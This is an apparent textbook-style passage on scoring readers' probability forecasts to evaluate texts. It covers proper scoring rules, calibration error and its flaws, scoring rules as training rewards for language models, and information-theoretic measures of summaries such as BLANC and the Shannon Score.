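| Text A | 0.99 | 0.70 | −1.39 | 0.294 |
| Text B | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.61 | 0.210 |
| No text | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.250 |

The log score for text A is $0.7\ln 0.99 + 0.3\ln 0.01$. Nearly all the loss comes from the second term, which covers the claims where the reader was almost certain and wrong. On both probability scores, readers of text A do worse than people who read nothing and answered 50% every time.

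### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule $S(r,y)$ gives a number to a forecast $r$ once the right answer $y$ is known. Let $\theta$ be the true probabilities of the possible answers. If higher scores are better, the rule is proper when no forecast has a better expected score than $\theta$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\theta}[S(\theta,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\theta}[S(r,y)] \quad \text{for every } r \text{ and } \theta$$

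A scoring rule is strictly proper when forecasting the true probabilities $\theta$ gives a better expected score than any other forecast. Readers don't know $\theta$, but the same inequality holds with their beliefs in its place, so a reader who wants the best expected score should report those beliefs honestly. The score creates no such incentive for a model reader that wasn't trained on it. Propriety still matters in that case, because a text gets the best expected score when its reader ends up with the true probabilities.

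Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". Three strictly proper rules are in common use:

$$\text{Log: } \ln r_y \qquad \text{Brier: } -\sum_k (r_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y])^2 \qquad \text{Spherical: } \frac{r_y}{\sqrt{\sum_k r_k^2}}$$

Here $r_k$ is the probability given to answer $k$, and $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Papers usually report the Brier score without the minus sign, as an error. For the newcomer who forecast 0.7 for the north stream, 0.2 for the west stream and 0.1 for the mill stream, the results are:

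| Right answer | Log score | Brier error | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North stream | −0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| West stream | −1.61 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| Mill stream | −2.30 | 1.34 | 0.14 |

If the north stream is right, the log score stays at −0.36 however the newcomer divides the other 30%, but the Brier error would rise from 0.14 to 0.18 if the newcomer gave all of it to the west stream. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 1979 proof that any proper rule that depends only on the probability of the right answer is equivalent to the log score.

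For yes-or-no questions, researchers often score only the probability $r$ that the reader gives to yes. The score is then $(r-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. This is half of the full sum, so a reader who knows nothing and gives each answer 50% scores 0.25 instead of 0.5. The yes-or-no examples here use this halved score.

### Why the log and Brier rules are proper

For a yes-or-no question, let $\theta$ be the true probability of yes and $r$ the reported one. The expected log score is $\theta\ln r + (1-\theta)\ln(1-r)$, and its derivative with respect to $r$ is:

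$$\frac{\theta}{r} - \frac{1-\theta}{1-r} = \frac{\theta - r}{r(1-r)}$$

This is positive when $r$ is below $\theta$ and negative when $r$ is above it. The expected score therefore rises until $r=\theta$ and falls afterwards, so it is highest only when the reader reports the true probability.

The expected Brier error can be rearranged:

$$\theta(1-r)^2 + (1-\theta)r^2 = (r-\theta)^2 + \theta(1-\theta)$$

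The reader can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $r=\theta$. For text A, the first term is $(0.99-0.70)^2 = 0.084$, which is exactly how much worse it scores than text B.

Absolute error, $|r-y|$, looks just as reasonable but is improper. Its expected value is

$$\theta(1-r) + (1-\theta)r = \theta + r(1-2\theta),$$

which is a straight line in $r$. When $\theta$ is above one half, the line slopes down all the way to $r=1$, so the reader should always claim certainty. By this rule text A, with an expected error of 0.304, beats text B, with 0.42. Averaging the probability that readers gave to the right answer has the same fault, since on a yes-or-no question that probability is one minus the absolute error. So does drawing one answer at random from a simulated reader's forecast and marking it right or wrong, because the expected mark equals that probability.

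*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes accuracy as proper but not strictly proper. Readers can't expect to score better by misreporting their forecasts, but forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same score.

### Choosing between proper rules

All proper rules give the best expected score to the same forecast, but they differ in which errors they penalize most. The decisions that a forecast might inform help explain why. Suppose the town can book water tankers before the summer, at a cost equal to a share $c$ of the damage that an unprepared town would suffer in a shortage. It should book them if the probability of a shortage is above $c$. If the forecast is below $c$ and a shortage comes, the town loses $1-c$ more than it had to. If the forecast is above $c$ and no shortage comes, it wastes $c$.

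*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) presents strictly proper rules for yes-or-no questions as weighted averages of these losses over all values of $c$. The Brier rule weights every $c$ equally. The log rule weights each by $1/(c(1-c))$, so decisions with $c$ near 0 or 1 count the most. Accuracy depends only on decisions with $c=0.5$, which is why texts A and B get the same accuracy.

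Now suppose that the true probability is 80%, that one text leads its reader to forecast 70%, and that another leads its reader to 90%. The expected loss compared with a forecast of 80% is:

| Reader's forecast | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 90% | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

The log rule ranks the first text higher, the spherical rule ranks the second higher, and the Brier rule ties them. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that, in general, the log rule penalizes too much uncertainty less than too little, while the spherical rule does the opposite. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Asking more questions therefore won't resolve the disagreement, and the evaluator should pick a rule that suits the readers' decisions before seeing any results. If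 false confidence is the main danger, as in a clinical note, the log rule is the natural choice. Its scores can also be interpreted directly as information, measured in bits.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A reader's Brier error combines three things that an evaluator may want to know separately. Group the questions by the reader's forecast, so that $n_k$ of the $N$ questions have the forecast $r_k$ and a share $o_k$ of those turn out to be yes. If $\bar o$ is the share of yes answers overall, the average Brier error is:

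$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(r_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Calibration error is the gap between what the reader forecast and what happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate questions with different answers. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

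Say an exam has 100 yes-or-no questions, and half of the answers are yes. Readers of text C forecast a 50% chance of yes on every question. Readers of text D forecast 90% on 50 questions, 40 of which are yes, and 10% on the other 50, 10 of which are yes. Readers of text E divide the questions the same way but forecast 80% and 20%.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
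| Text C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Text D | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Text E | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Readers of texts D and E learned to make the same distinctions between questions, but D's readers were too confident. Milder wording in D would fix that. Changing the tone of text C wouldn't help, because its readers can't distinguish between the questions.

The uncertainty term is the same for all texts tested on the same questions, but it differs between exams. If 90% of the answers are yes, a reader who forecasts 90% for everything gets a Brier error of 0.09 without learning anything, so Brier errors from different exams aren't comparable. The split of the Brier error into terms is exact only if all forecasts in a group are equal. When the evaluator has to group similar forecasts, small extra terms appear. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version of the split that works for any proper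 scoring rule.

### Expected calibration error

Many papers report calibration alone, as the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the evaluator sorts forecasts into $B$ bins, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average forecast $\bar r_b$ in each bin with the share of yes answers $o_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|o_b - \bar r_b\big|$$

For multiple-choice questions, evaluators usually take the probability the reader gave to the top answer and compare it with whether that answer is right. This is a weaker test than checking the probabilities of all the options.

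The ECE is 0 for text C, 0 for text E and 0.1 for text D. An evaluator who used only this measure would put the useless text C level with E and ahead of D. A constant forecast always has this advantage. The weighted average of the bins' gaps can't be smaller than the overall gap:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|o_b-\bar r_b| \;\ge\; |\bar o - \bar r|$$

The right-hand side is the ECE of a reader who replaces every forecast with their own average, $\bar r$. So giving every question this same forecast never makes the ECE worse, and makes it zero if $\bar r$ equals the overall share of yes answers.

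Expected calibration error (ECE) can penalise a perfect forecaster. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025), a forecaster knows the true probabilities, which all lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Without bins, each forecast is unique, so the evaluator compares it with a single outcome of 0 or 1 and finds a gap of at least 1/3. Someone who always says 50% gets an ECE close to zero. Bins reduce the perfect forecaster's penalty, but the constant forecast still scores better.

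Hartline and colleagues propose a replacement that splits the forecasts into two bins at a random point, squares the total error in each bin, and averages over all possible splits. Honest forecasts have the best expected score under this measure. But a constant forecast at the right level still scores close to zero in a large sample, because the measure tests only calibration.

*RCProb* (2026) compared methods for turning complex classifiers into simpler, readable ones. The method with the lowest ECE had an average predicted probability of 0.723 and was right 71.7% of the time. The paper's own method averaged 0.910 and was right 86.1% of the time. The first method was better calibrated, but its Brier and log scores were much worse. An evaluator should therefore report ECE only alongside a proper score, such as the Brier or log score.

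### Zeros and unbounded penalties

If a reader gives the right answer a probability of zero, the log score is minus infinity, and so is the average over the whole exam. The usual remedy is to set a floor, such as by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. The evaluator should publish the floor because its size affects the results. One zero in 100 questions lowers the average log score by 0.07 with a floor of 0.001 and by 0.14 with a floor of one in a million.

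A floor can also make the rule slightly improper. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about their own log score in *ALPHABET*. Suppose a reader's actual beliefs about the three streams are 98%, 1% and 1%, and the floor is 1%. Reporting 100%, 0% and 0% instead scores higher if the first stream is right and the same if either of the others is, because the floor raises 0% to 1%. Asking readers to give every option at least 1% prevents this for anyone whose beliefs are all above that level.

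The Brier error doesn't have this problem because it can't exceed 1 on a yes-or-no question. It is also safer when the answer key contains mistakes. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a reader who assigns a probability of 0.999 to every true answer loses about 0.14 on the average log score but at most 0.02 on the average Brier error. But the Brier rule gives nearly the same error to forecasts of 1% and 0.01% for an event that happens, and that difference could matter a great deal to an insurer or a dam inspector.

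### Open-ended answers

A forecast needs a list of possible answers, and a question such as "Who designed the dam?" doesn't supply one. The evaluator can collect plausible names, add the right one and an option for "someone else", and ask for a probability for each. The list has to be the same for every text and mustn't include one person under two names, since readers would split their probability between the two.

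Another option is to ask for one answer and the probability that it is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train language models because listing every possible answer is generally impractical. The score should also reward a correct answer, because a reader scored only on the stated probability could name someone who obviously didn't design the dam, give that answer 0%, and get a perfect Brier score.

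Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer. With an honest probability $\theta$ of being right, the expected total is

$$\theta - \theta(1-\theta) = \theta^2,$$

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Replacing the Brier term with the log score breaks this. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected total of $0.5 + \ln 0.5 = -0.19$, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, gets 0. A reader would need to be about 65% sure before a sincere answer was worth giving. Any proper rule with a bounded penalty can avoid this problem if the point for correctness is large enough.

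In one experiment, a small model trained with the combined reward answered 62.1% of questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03. The same model rewarded only for correctness answered 63.0% correctly, with an ECE of 0.37.

### Probabilities stated in words

Readers should give their forecasts as numbers, because words like "possible" are too vague to score. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. They also take the word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

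An evaluator who has only verbal answers can use a table to convert them to probabilities. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. For example, "tossup" converts to 50% and "definite" to 99%. The table records what people take these expressions to mean, which may differ from how often a model is right when it uses them. Duan and colleagues used the table to predict which answers from two models were right. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o's answers to a set of school mathematics problems.

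The text can also express doubt in words, and then the choice of reader matters. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys and compared the replies with averages from human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others higher probabilities than people do. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

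If the claims that a report calls "possible" are true 37% of the time, a typical person would forecast them well, but a typical model's forecasts would be 14 percentage points too high. A writer that adjusted its wording to suit the model would mislead people. Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models assigned a higher probability to an expression of confidence when they already believed the claim, which is another way a reader's prior knowledge can affect the score.

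### Scoring rules as training rewards

In theory, a forecaster trained for long enough on any strictly proper rule should learn the same honest forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule matters when training is limited. They trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. Each copy saw only news from before a cutoff date and was rewarded under one of five strictly proper rules once the outcome was known. The data, number of training steps and settings were the same for all copies.

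Two of the rules were from the beta family, which lets the designer choose which decisions count most. In terms of the tanker example, Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low values of $c$ and Beta(8,8) to values near 0.5. On 965 new questions, with five forecasts for each, the results were:

| Training reward | Log score | Brier error | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
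| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. All five rewards improved the forecasts. Beta(8,8) helped least, perhaps because only 28.5% of the events happened and this rule gives little weight to differences between low probabilities.

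The ranking of the log and Brier rewards on Brier error is not reliable. In the main comparison, the Brier-trained model had a slightly lower Brier error (0.1648 against 0.1653). When Turtel and colleagues repeated both conditions with three random starting points, the log-trained models had the lower average (0.1651 against 0.1662). Individual runs with the same reward differed by more than the two averages did. Average AUC was identical, and the log-trained models still did better on log score and ECE.

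A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a more stable difference. The Brier-trained models made more use of relevant information, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less bias and less random variation. Averaging reduces random variation, so the Brier reward may suit systems that average several forecasts. The models' output also ranged from 363 tokens per forecast with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so the reward may not be the only cause of the differences.

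The figures also show the weakness of ECE. A forecaster that always answered 27%, the share of yes answers in the training questions, would have had an ECE of 0.015 on the new questions, better than any model's. Its Brier error would have been 0.204, worse than any model's, including the untrained one's.

Training can also undo a proper rule's incentive for honest forecasts. One common method samples several forecasts for a question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. Ye and colleagues proved that this can move the model's learned forecast away from the honest one. The division shrinks the training updates more for outcomes under which scores vary more, as if those outcomes were less probable. Both they and Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason.

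### When the writer and the reader differ

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. In reader-based evaluation, the reader makes the forecast, but the writer receives the score. The writer therefore does best when the reader arrives at the true probability, regardless of what the text says to get them there.

Suppose the writer knows that a claim has a 70% chance of being true, but the reader overreacts to stated probabilities and turns 70% into 90%. If the writer states 70%, the reader's expected Brier error is $(0.9-0.7)^2 + 0.21 = 0.25$, the same as for a reader who learned nothing and forecast 50%. The expected log score is −0.76, which is worse than the −0.69 for forecasting 50%. To get the best score, the writer has to understate the probability. If the reader multiplies all log odds by the same factor, the best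 number to state is 58%, which this reader turns into 70%. A reader who takes numbers at face value would then be misled into forecasting 58% instead of 70%.

People can also underreact to advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people questions such as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic. The participants then saw advice labelled as coming from an AI, with its confidence marked on a scale, and could revise their answers. They did so only about half the time. The researchers fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to find how much to exaggerate the advice's confidence.

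In new experiments with 50 people per task, the exaggerated advice generally led to more accurate final answers than the original advice. When two of the tasks were repeated with British participants, accuracy improved by 5.2 percentage points more with the exaggerated advice. People also became more confident in the right answers, but this is weaker evidence. The researchers measured it by subtracting confidence in wrong answers from confidence in right ones, which has the same flaw as absolute error, because the score improves when people who are usually right exaggerate their confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

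Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it had. When the forecaster is someone reading a text, the split shows whether a low score is the fault of the text or the reader. In the overreaction example, the text contains everything the writer knows, so the extra 0.04 of Brier error is entirely a reporting gap caused by the reader.

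The evaluator can correct for a reader's consistent overreaction by using a separate set of questions to measure how often the reader's 90% forecasts come true. If 70% do, the evaluator scores those forecasts as 70%, and the writer no longer gains by understating. The corrected score shows what the text conveyed, but the uncorrected score is the better guide to the reader's decisions, because the reader still believes 90% and will act on it. Neither score directly measures the writer's candour. To measure that, the evaluator has to score the probabilities stated in the text against the outcomes.

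## Measuring the information a text gives its reader

Unlike the Brier and spherical scores, the log score measures a reader's improvement after reading a text as an amount of information, in Claude Shannon's 1948 sense. An evaluator can therefore compare what a reader learned with what an ideal reader could have learned from the same text. Researchers have also used this idea to grade summaries without writing any questions.

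### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

The **surprisal** of an outcome with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, an outcome with a one in eight chance has 3 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. The log score is the negative of the right answer's surprisal, usually computed with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Dividing the score by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits.

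**Entropy** is the average surprisal of an answer $Y$ for someone who knows the true probabilities:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

If each of the three streams is equally likely to be the reservoir's main source, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If their probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, it is 1.16 bits.

**Mutual information** is the average amount by which a text $Z$ reduces that entropy:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

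Here $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average entropy that remains after reading. A single text can leave a reader less certain, for instance by casting doubt on something that seemed settled, but the average reduction in entropy over all texts can't be negative.

Now suppose that a reader starts with the true probabilities $p(y)$ and updates correctly to $p(y \mid z)$. The expected improvement in the log score is

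$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(Y \mid Z) - \log_2 p(Y)\big] = -H(Y \mid Z) + H(Y) = I(Y;Z),$$

because each logarithm averages to minus an entropy. For this reader, the gain in bits is exactly the mutual information. (With the Brier score, the same calculation gives the resolution.)

### What a fallible reader gets

Real readers don't update correctly. Take a text that answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, and a reader who starts at 50% on each. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.881, so the text carries 0.119 bits per question. What the reader gains depends on how far they trust it:

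| Probability the reader gives to the text's answer | Average change in log score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.088 |
| 0.7 | +0.119 |
| 0.8 | +0.078 |
| 0.9 | −0.103 |
| 0.99 | −1.003 |

For a reader who trusts the text 90%, the average is $0.7\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.3\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -0.103$. Anyone who trusts it more than about 86% would have done better not to read it, although the text contains the same information for everyone.

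For any reader, the expected gain has three parts:

$$\text{gain} = I(Y;Z) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[D(p(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,f(\cdot,z))\big] \;+\; D(p\,\|\,f_0)$$

Here $f(\cdot,z)$ is the reader's forecast with the text, $f_0$ is the forecast without it, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. The middle term is the loss from misjudging the text, which is 0.222 bits for the reader at 0.9. The last term is the reader's initial error, and the larger it is, the more the reader can gain. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of claim are true but a reader assumes 50%. A text that gives only the 70% figure has no mutual information with any particular claim, because it is the same for all of them, but it still improves the reader's score by 0.119 bits per claim.

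### Usable information

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with infinite computing power could decode them, but they are useless to anyone else.

Their alternative, usable information or $\mathcal{V}$-information, limits the reader to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible prediction methods. (This $\mathcal{V}$ is unrelated to the average score $V$.) Each method $f$ takes a text, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a forecast. The definitions follow those of entropy and mutual information, but use the best method in the set:

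$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require $\mathcal{V}$ to include the option of ignoring the text, so usable information is never negative.

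A text can add usable information without adding any new facts. Suppose a newcomer has the reservoir's capacity, daily consumption and dry-season inflow, and a second text adds only that the supply would last 400 days. An ideal reader learns nothing from this, because it follows from the three figures. But a newcomer who can't do the calculation might go from assigning 25% to each of four options to assigning 97% to the right one, a gain of 1.96 bits. Putting the same facts in a clearer order or translating them can help in the same way.

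Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a text cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes this description, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, since the theorem holds for mutual information but doesn't apply to usable information.

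Usable information can also differ from a reader's gain. The best method in a reasonable set would assign a 70% probability to the text above being right, which matches how often it is right, so the usable information would be 0.119 bits. An overconfident reader with no other method to fall back on still loses 0.103 bits. An evaluator who tests one prompted model measures that model's gain, which can be negative.

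To apply the idea to single examples, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information:

$$\text{PVI}(z \to y) = \log_2 g'[z](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

They train one copy of a model, $g'$, on texts with their answers, and another, $g$, on the answers alone. They then compare the probabilities the two copies give to the right answer on new examples, and average the results to estimate the usable information. For a well-trained reader of a text that is right 70% of the time, a question the text answers correctly scores $\log_2(0.7/0.5) = 0.49$ bits, and one it answers wrongly scores −0.74 bits. The weighted average is again 0.119 bits.

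Negative values can help an evaluator find mistakes in an answer key. Some of the lowest-valued examples in two standard datasets turned out to have wrong labels. The measure also falls when a model loses confidence, before accuracy shows the change. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained their models for too long, the usable information dropped to its lowest level while accuracy had barely fallen. Training two copies of today's large models is inconvenient, so *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts the calculation to prompting.

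### Predicting the source document

If the text summarizes a source document, the evaluator can skip the questions and test whether the text helps a reader predict the document. Shannon had people guess a message one letter at a time, and the more guesses they needed, the more information the message held. In the late 1990s, researchers used this game to test summaries. Students who had read a 300-word newspaper article needed about 11 extra guesses to reproduce it, those who had read only a summary needed about 150, and those who had read neither needed over 1,100. Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2022) recount in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* that guessing without help sometimes took more than three hours, so the game was too slow for regular use.

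Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, replaced the students with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The main version of their measure, BLANC, works as follows:

1. A program takes a sentence from the document and hides every sixth word, skipping words with fewer than four letters.
2. BERT fills in the blanks with the summary placed in front of the sentence.
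3. BERT fills in the same blanks with a row of full stops, as long as the summary, in its place.
4. The program shifts the blanks along until it has hidden every eligible word once, then moves to the next sentence.

$$\text{BLANC} = \frac{n_{\text{summary only}} - n_{\text{full stops only}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

The numerator is the number of blanks that BERT filled correctly only when given the summary, minus the number it filled correctly only when given the full stops. If there are 1,000 blanks and these counts are 130 and 30, the score is 0.10. The score is therefore the gain in BERT's accuracy when it is given the summary instead of the full stops. Typical scores are between 0 and 0.3.

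Ten annotators rated 555 machine-written news summaries on a five-point scale. BLANC agreed with their average rating at least as well as about three of the ten annotators agreed with the others. ROUGE did about as well, but it needs a human-written reference for every document. A follow-up, *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), reported that better settings made BLANC about as sensitive as a human annotator to almost all the qualities tested.

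Egan and colleagues returned to Shannon's original quantity. Their reader, GPT-2, predicts each word from the ones before it, so adding up the surprisals of the words gives the surprisal of a whole document $t$, written $h(t)$. They place the summary $z$ in front of the document and calculate the surprisal again:

$$\text{Information Difference} = h(t) - h(t \mid z), \qquad \text{Shannon Score} = \frac{h(t) - h(t \mid z)}{h(t) - h(t \mid t)}$$

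The Shannon Score divides this reduction by the reduction when GPT-2 has the document itself. Having the document corresponds to being in the group of students who had read the whole article.

In one example, a news story about a whale's record migration had a surprisal of 580. A good one-sentence summary reduced this to 482, and the story itself reduced it to 52. The summary's Information Difference is therefore 98, and its Shannon Score is 0.19, which is 98 divided by the story's own reduction of 528. But a nonsense sentence made mostly of words from the story reduced the surprisal to 540, so it scored about 40% as high as the good summary.

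Egan and colleagues tested both measures on SummEval, in which three experts rated summaries of 100 news articles by 17 systems. These are the correlations between each measure's ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking:

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Difference | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Shannon Score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
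| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The two new measures were the only ones to rank in the top five on every quality. But with only 17 systems, correlations below about 0.36 could be due to chance, and small differences between measures mean little. The length of the passages a system copied from the article predicted the experts' consistency ratings as well as either new measure did.

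A newer test has a model fill in blanks instead of adding up the surprisal of a whole text. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can summarise the range of answers it might give to a question. The researchers sample 50 answers from the model, then take a further answer and hide one word at a time. A second model predicts each hidden word twice, once from the summary and once from the 50 answers. The summary is better when the two predictions are closer.

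This measure scored complete summaries higher than ones that left out some possibilities in 94.2% of cases. A variant that compared the probabilities of whole answers did so in 45.7% of cases, which is no better than chance. The task is different from condensing an article, so the result doesn't overturn the SummEval ranking.

### Mutual information across many documents

The measures so far grade one summary at a time. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, instead grade a summarising system by the mutual information $I(T;Z)$ between many source documents $T$ and their summaries $Z$. Their argument starts from a reader who has to do some unknown task, such as sorting documents by topic, with only the summaries. If $P_e$ is the error rate of the best possible method, then

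$$P_e \le 1 - \kappa\, e^{I(T;Z)},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the summaries and the information is in nats (units based on natural logarithms). More mutual information means a lower limit on the error. A second formula gives a minimum error, which can only stay the same or fall as the information increases.

The first limit is very weak in practice. It must also hold when the "summary" is a copy of the document, so $\kappa$ can't be larger than $e^{-H(T)}$. Even with the largest possible $\kappa$, the formula allows an error rate of 99.9% if a summary leaves out just 10 bits of a document's detail. Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may be loose, so the case for COSMIC depends on its experiments.

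COSMIC converts each document and summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), fits a statistical model to these lists, and uses it to estimate the mutual information. The researchers then ran four classifiers on both documents and summaries and checked how often the labels matched. COSMIC's correlations with these match rates were between 0.56 and 0.63. BERTScore, an older measure of similarity in meaning, did better on all four tasks, slightly on some and clearly on others, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.75. COSMIC had a clear lead only in predicting how similar the embeddings of documents and summaries were, which is close to what it measures. On SummEval, its correlations were 0.23 for coherence, 0.53 for consistency, 0.47 for fluency and 0.54 for relevance. These are all lower than the Information Difference's, although COSMIC ranked the systems using summaries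 that the experts hadn't rated.

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, use a more direct estimate for systems in which a small model condenses documents for a larger one. For each summary $z$ of document $t_i$, they calculate

$$\log p(z \mid t_i) - \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} p(z \mid t_l)$$

and average the results. This compares the probability of writing the summary from its own document with the average probability of writing it from any of the $N$ documents. "The patient has several conditions and needs treatment" would fit every patient's file and score close to zero.

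The estimate can't exceed $\log N$, which for 20 documents is 4.3 bits. Once a summary is specific enough to identify its document, more detail can't raise the score. On a set of company reports, models with 3 billion parameters reached this maximum, so the measure couldn't distinguish them from larger ones. The measure did better when scores were below the maximum. On a set of web pages, its correlation with a model's perplexity (a measure of average surprisal) was −0.84, and on medical records, summaries with more information per token led to more accurate answers.

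Identifying the document from its summary isn't enough, because a summary can be recognisably about the right patient and still give the wrong dose of a drug. In the same study, the summary itself contained an incorrect answer in 36% of the cases where it caused a wrong answer.

### Compared with asking questions

These measures don't require anyone to write questions. Vasilyev and colleagues object to question-based scores because someone has to choose from a vast set of possible questions, which makes the result hard to reproduce. Anyone who runs BLANC with the same settings on the same document gets the same blanks.

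When a summary is scored by the bits it saves, nobody decides which details matter. Suppose a water survey gives the day of the year on which the dam opened and whether the water is safe to drink. A reader with no idea of the day has one chance in 365 of guessing it, so a summary that includes it can save about 8.5 bits. Including whether the water is safe saves only 1 bit for a reader who thought both answers equally likely. An evaluator who writes questions about the survey instead can leave out the opening day or give it little weight.

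The two approaches can therefore rank texts differently. In a small trial at a 1997 symposium, the guessing game gave equal scores to a machine-made extract, a human abstract and the full article. When participants answered questions instead, the extract scored about 30% higher than the abstract, and random sentences scored as well as the abstract. The trial was too small to show which differences were real.

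Longer texts also have an advantage, since every extra detail might help to predict something. BLANC scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of a summary relative to its document, compared with 0.31 for human ratings. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest dividing the score by relative length, or comparing only summaries of similar length. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) treats length and distortion as a trade-off, and defines the shortest possible summary for a given amount of distortion.

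Copying sentences from the document is another easy way to score well, because it makes the words in those sentences easy to predict. Across the 1,700 SummEval summaries, the average length of copied passages correlated at 0.46 with the Information Difference and at 0.20 with the experts' relevance ratings. BLANC has an optional rule that skips any sentence that also appears in the summary, but changing one word would get around it. Questions are harder to answer by copying if they are worded differently from the source and require some inference.

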